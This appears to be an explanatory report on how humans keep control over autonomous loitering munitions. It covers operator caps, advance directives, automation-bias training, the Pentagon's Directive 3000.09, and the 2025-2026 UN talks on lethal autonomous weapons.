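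A cap on munitions per operator protects her attention, but the right number is hard to choose because five munitions over a market may need more of her time than twelve over an empty depot. A cap on the rate of strikes is more suitable because it can be based on how long each review takes. If a review takes 30 seconds, one reviewer can handle at most two strikes a minute, however many munitions are in the air.

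A cap on the total number of strikes can limit the damage from a mistake, though it does not help the commander judge any individual strike. Suppose the software mistakes every plumber's truck in town for a launcher. If the munitions have to stop after three strikes and wait for a new authorisation, the mistake destroys at most three trucks, provided somebody looks at the wreckage before authorising more.

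Limits on an attack's area and duration make the major's original assessment more likely to stay true until the attack ends, though they give him no new context while it is under way. In the earlier example, there was an 89% chance that civilians would reach at least one of the twelve sites within ninety minutes. Limiting the attack to ten minutes lowers that chance to 22%, and also limiting it to three sites lowers it to 6%.

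Restricting the types of target can remove the need for the judgements that software is worst at. If the munitions may attack only launchers, nobody has to rely on software to tell a fighter from a herder with a rifle. But the restriction still depends on the recognition software, which can mistake a truck carrying a drainage pipe for a launcher.

Commanders can weaken these limits by renewing a ten-minute authorisation nine times without looking at anything new, or by raising a cap whenever the enemy attacks. Jamming satellite navigation could also send a munition outside its permitted area without its software detecting the error. An order to break off the attack whenever the link fails would prevent some unsupervised strikes, but it would also remove the resistance to jamming that armies want from these weapons.

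### Deciding in advance

Devitt proposes a more elaborate way to decide beforehand, a signed "advance control directive" that sets out what a weapon may do while nobody can intervene. She takes the idea from the directives patients write to refuse certain treatments if they later become unable to decide for themselves.

The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers, operational experts and specialists in simulation. They would simulate a fast attack in slow motion so that people could examine each decision, and test a swarm against many risks. They would then set the conditions under which the weapon may act. The directive would describe the weapon and where it can safely operate, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, who is responsible for what, and which records the weapon must keep. In action, the weapon would compare what its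 sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive.

This mainly affects accountability. It moves the decision to a time when people can think and ties a named commander to the risks he accepted. Devitt adds that a commander would not be morally responsible for what he signed if he had been given incomplete information to suit someone else's agenda.

The main objection is that a plan cannot include facts that arise after it is made. A directive can forbid an attack if there are civilians within 50 metres, but it cannot include the fact that children reached the launcher at 10:03. Someone or something has to detect them, and if the munition's software doesn't, the rule has no effect.

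Devitt largely concedes the problem, citing extensive evidence that medical directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because patients' conditions change quickly and in ways that nobody discussed. She replies that designers can restrict what a machine does more tightly than anyone can restrict what happens to a patient, so a directive may work for some tasks. Less controversial examples include robots searching a tunnel for trapped miners and a torpedo sent to disable a ship. She leaves open whether any particular weapon should be allowed to operate under a directive.

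The comparison with medicine also leaves out the people at the bedside. A doctor or relative can see that the patient's situation differs from the one the directive was written for, and can interpret the directive accordingly. Once the link is lost, nobody can do this for a munition over the town. It could be programmed to hold fire whenever the scene is unfamiliar, but it would first have to recognise that. In one of Devitt's own examples, a sensor reports a truck with 95% confidence when it is pointed at cardboard cut-outs of wheels.

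### Practising with wrong advice

Training can change how much people rely on the software, but telling them that it makes mistakes seems to achieve little. Parasuraman and colleagues warned all their participants that the software was unreliable, and many still stopped checking it. Practice in which the software actually makes errors works better, at least in the laboratory.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, had 24 people run a simulated industrial plant with software that diagnosed faults. People who had experienced software failures during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though some complacency remained. People who followed a false diagnosis tended to have checked less. The study is stronger evidence that this kind of training increases checking than that it prevents wrong decisions.

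Skitka, Mosier and colleagues also tested training that taught people about automation bias. Trained participants followed wrong advice less often, but they missed just as many problems that the automation had failed to report. Such training might therefore help the munitions operator reject the wrong label on the plumber's truck, but not notice the clinic that the software failed to report.

A practice session could be short. If the software is wrong one time in ten, an operator who reviews 200 proposals at 30 seconds each will encounter about 20 mistakes in 100 minutes. She should learn the right answer after each proposal, because she may never learn it in combat. Including mistakes more often would save time, but it might teach her to reject good advice.

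An operator who will fight with twelve munitions also needs to practise with twelve, because Daly's participants accepted more advice they distrusted when their load was heavier. Even if training teaches her to doubt the software, she may not have time to act on that doubt. Training can also become outdated. Puscas points out that operators of systems that keep learning need additional training methods, because they have to keep revising their understanding of what the machine does.

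### Restoring context or recording a presence

One way to tell whether a measure is useful or just paperwork is to ask whether the operator could learn something from it that would make her refuse an attack.

| Measure | Link it mainly acts on | Does it restore context? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons, predictions and uncertainty | Information | Partly; it cannot show what the software missed |
| Approval mode | Reliance | No, but the attack waits for her |
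| Wide picture before the label | Information | Yes, if the link and her time allow it |
| Question about the surroundings | Information | Yes, if she has to look to answer it |
| One-click confirmation or reason | Accountability | No; it only records her presence |
| More automation under heavy workload | Attention | Only if it frees time for looking at targets |
| More reviewers | Attention | Yes, if they have time and different views |
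| Caps on munitions and rate of strikes | Attention | No, but they leave time for it |
| Limits on area and duration | Information | No, but earlier facts stay valid for longer |
| Advance control directive | Accountability | No; it records an earlier judgement |
| Practice with machine errors | Reliance | No, but she is more likely to look |

An army can test these safeguards together in an exercise by adding civilian trucks mislabelled as launchers to the list of proposed targets and counting how many the operators approve. If they approve nearly all of the trucks, their signatures in the log are evidence only that someone was at the console.

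## National and international rules on human control

An army that tests its safeguards this way does so largely by choice. Neither the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons nor the text that states have negotiated in Geneva limits how many weapons one person may supervise. Both give more detail on what that person should know, but this is mostly how the weapon works, and neither requires the operator to know what is next to the target.

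### The American directive

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last reissued in January 2023, binds only the US Department of Defense. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not define those levels. American officials have explained that no single level suits every weapon and situation, and that the judgment can concern how, when, where and why to use a weapon. It need not concern each target, so a commander could exercise it by studying a depot for an hour and then launching twelve munitions that nobody can call back.

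The directive also requires training in what the weapon can and cannot do, and displays that trained operators readily understand. If a weapon cannot finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must break off or request more instructions. An operator who knows that one label in ten is wrong has the knowledge these rules require, even if she does not know there is a clinic beside the launcher. Protection of the clinic is covered by the law of armed conflict, which the directive requires her to follow.

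Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development starts and again before troops receive them. They could reject a console that puts one operator in charge of twelve munitions. But weapons that can work only in approval mode do not need this review, no matter how many one operator directs.

The directive's emphasis on judgement fits the American argument that an operator who approves strikes by reflex has control but isn't using judgement. That is a good reason not to treat approval mode as enough, but it doesn't show that control is unnecessary, because somebody may still have to stop the attack if children reach the launcher after the munitions have left.

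The Pentagon does not appear to have revised the directive in 2026, and an article in Just Security argued in July that the directive's definitions still needed an update. The Pentagon did revise its targeting doctrine, a separate document, in April. According to the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the new doctrine states that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide any. Doctrine guides how forces plan attacks and does not repeal a directive, so a completely autonomous weapon would still need the senior officials' approval unless an exemption or waiver applied.

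### The Geneva text in December 2025

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) worked on "elements of an instrument", material for a possible agreement whose legal force they left open. The group's *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 sets out what it had provisionally agreed.

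The December text called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed measures that states should take to ensure it. A person had to assess the legal obligations. Those responsible for using the weapon had to be able to anticipate and control its effects, partly through limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks the weapon could make by itself. Someone had to be able to switch the weapon off in time, or it had to destroy or disable itself. The text also asked for understandable interfaces, training, and measures against automation bias "as much as possible". An army could claim to have met that last request by putting a warning in the manual, although warnings alone did little to reduce automation bias in laboratory studies.

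The limit on the number of attacks comes closest to a limit on weapons per person, but its effect depends on what counts as one weapon system. The text defined an autonomous weapon system as a combination of "one or more weapons" and other components. If the twelve munitions form a single system, a limit of three attacks stops the group after three strikes. If each munition is a separate system, the limit has no effect, because a loitering munition can attack only once.

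A commander could also satisfy much of the list without anyone supervising the attack. Ten drones sent into one field, as near Bakhmut, cover a limited area and can make at most ten attacks before their batteries run out. If they also destroyed themselves when power ran low, nobody would need a way to recall them. The commander would still have to anticipate their effects, so for such an attack the December text relied almost entirely on what people knew before launch.

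### What changed by September 2026

The chair circulated a new draft in July and a revised one on 3 September, and explained the revisions in a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Earlier wording asked states to ensure that people understood the weapon. The chair considered understanding "difficult to ensure", so one revision asked only that the weapon could be understood. An operator's failure to understand her munitions had been evidence that her state had fallen short, but under the new wording a clear manual might be enough, even if she never had time to read it.

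According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the group formally adopted its report on 4 September, although the chair had stopped the clock and the talks ran into the next morning. By then the delegates had changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". In OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*, a campaigner who attended says the United States led the states that wanted "control" to come first, followed by Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea. Egypt objected that control means little without judgement, and that the new order might let a state comply just by fitting safety devices to the machine.

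Egypt's premise is close to the American argument about the operator who presses a button by reflex, yet the two states wanted opposite wordings, probably because of where the word "human" is placed. In the final word order, "human" applies only to "judgement", which leaves room for control by a timer, a geographical boundary or other software. Human Rights Watch had asked states to apply "human" to both "judgement" and "control" in a statement delivered on 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

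Ireland and Norway won a partial remedy. The adopted text states that "regardless of how control is exercised", people need to judge which measures the law requires and carry them out. Deciding how many munitions one operator can handle is arguably such a measure, so a commander who never considered this would struggle to claim compliance.

Other changes appear in Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) and in delegates' comments from a week later, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

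| Subject | December 2025 | September 2026 | Source for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | Human judgement and control | Control and human judgement, plus a need to judge which measures the law requires | OhmyNews |
| Knowledge of the weapon | People understand it | People can understand it | United Nations |
| Law to comply with | International law, especially the law of armed conflict | The law of armed conflict only | Human Rights Watch |
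| Ethical considerations | Due regard for them | Removed | Human Rights Watch |
| Making, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully | States refrain, with narrow exceptions | Removed | United Nations |
| Weapon changing its own mission limits | Not significantly, unless a person intervenes | Left for later talks | United Nations |

Human Rights Watch also regretted that the December text dropped the July draft's references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

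It is less clear whether the report kept the limits on target types, duration, area and number of attacks. These limits had been part of the practical guidance on applying human judgement and control. Panama complained that the report left out some of that guidance, but Human Rights Watch did not list the limits among the deletions.

The text's definition of an autonomous weapon also appears to leave out weapons that attack only a "specific group of targets" chosen by people. According to OhmyNews, Pakistan feared that a profile, such as people in uniform carrying weapons, might count as a specific group, and that the text would then not cover machines that select which people to attack. The chair addressed this before adoption, in remarks transcribed by the United Nations. He counted a particular formation as a specific group but not a whole class of targets, as the Pentagon's directive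 does, so a weapon sent to attack "rocket launchers in this town" would still meet the definition.

### What the Red Cross and the states want

In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026), the ICRC urged states to keep the detailed measures on human judgement and add two restrictions. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The other would limit all other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and radars. The ICRC contrasts these with a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers but returns to civilian use before the strike.

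States adopted neither of these restrictions. Like the major's "rocket launchers only", they would spare an operator some of the hardest judgements. But one operator could still use the twelve munitions against launchers, because launchers are military by nature, and she would still need to know about the clinic.

Campaigners want the rules to go further on what users must know about a system. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) calls users' functional understanding of a system a key component of meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) explains that the campaign, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol.

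By September, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. Austria argued that another mandate only to discuss the issue would settle nothing. It joined Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in proposing negotiations, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV.

The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The United States wanted flexibility in how people exercise judgement. It praised the adopted paragraphs on control and judgement and asked for several more years of technical work and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Russia told the September meeting that human control matters, but that states should choose its forms and methods, and it saw no convincing case for new restrictions.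 Under that approach, each army would set its own ratio of weapons to operators.

Türkiye joined the consensus only after recording its interpretation of the text. It holds that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also opposes using the text as a basis for a binding treaty. Türkiye is probably right about constant control, because even the December text allowed a weapon that could disable itself instead of one that a person could switch off. Under Türkiye's interpretation, one operator could supervise twelve munitions, or stop supervising them after launch, as long as the attack complied with existing law.

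### The November 2026 outcome

The convention's Review Conference ended early on 21 November. The parties gave the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol, according to Anews. The conference did not produce a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate".

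More than 100 states wanted a treaty, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), which relays a report in The Guardian. But the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. The Guardian described Russia as obstructing tougher limits by drawing out the talks. Ukraine either supported a protocol or was willing to accept one, although its forces are among the leading users of these drones.

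Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that, the month before, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call to negotiate an instrument. One state cannot block a General Assembly vote, but the vote cannot bind states that object.

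### A legal limit on weapons per operator

A treaty could cap the number of autonomous weapons one person may supervise. The main advantage of a cap would be that people could check compliance. A commander could count the weapons before launch, and an investigator could later compare the staffing plan with the cap. A cap would also give an army a reason to refuse a manufacturer's offer of a console for ninety-six drones.

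The convention already contains numerical rules. For example, its amended protocol on mines allows no more than 10% of remotely delivered anti-personnel mines to fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Engineers can test in advance how reliably mines self-destruct, but the number of munitions an operator can supervise depends on what she finds when they arrive.

Suppose each proposed target takes 30 seconds to review, and the operator should spend no more than 80% of her time on reviews. Over a quiet depot, each munition proposes a target every ten minutes and takes up 5% of her time, so she can supervise sixteen. Over a busy street, each proposes one every minute and takes up half her time, so she can supervise only one. A cap of five munitions per operator would be eleven fewer than she could manage over the depot, but over the street it would allow enough munitions to create two and a half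 hours of reviews every hour.

A fixed number fits air defence particularly badly, because a crew facing a hundred incoming drones may need to release fifty interceptors at once.

States would also have to agree on what to count. If a swarm counted as one weapon, the cap would hardly restrict anyone. If the cap covered only weapons under supervision, an army could comply by removing the operator, as in the attack near Bakhmut. The cap would have to cover every weapon launched on a commander's authority, and it still wouldn't address a single drone that keeps flying after losing its link. Because the talks need consensus, states might also set the cap high enough to suit those with the largest swarms, which could then cite it as permission.

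A more flexible version could follow American rules for small civilian drones, which limit a pilot to flying one at a time unless the aviation regulator grants a waiver to an operator who shows that flying more is safe. A weapons treaty could likewise set a low default limit and let a state exceed it for a particular weapon and type of mission, once tests had shown that operators supervising the higher number still caught mislabelled targets. This would suit the depot and the street better than one limit for both. But each army would probably grade its own tests, and other states could not easily check the results.
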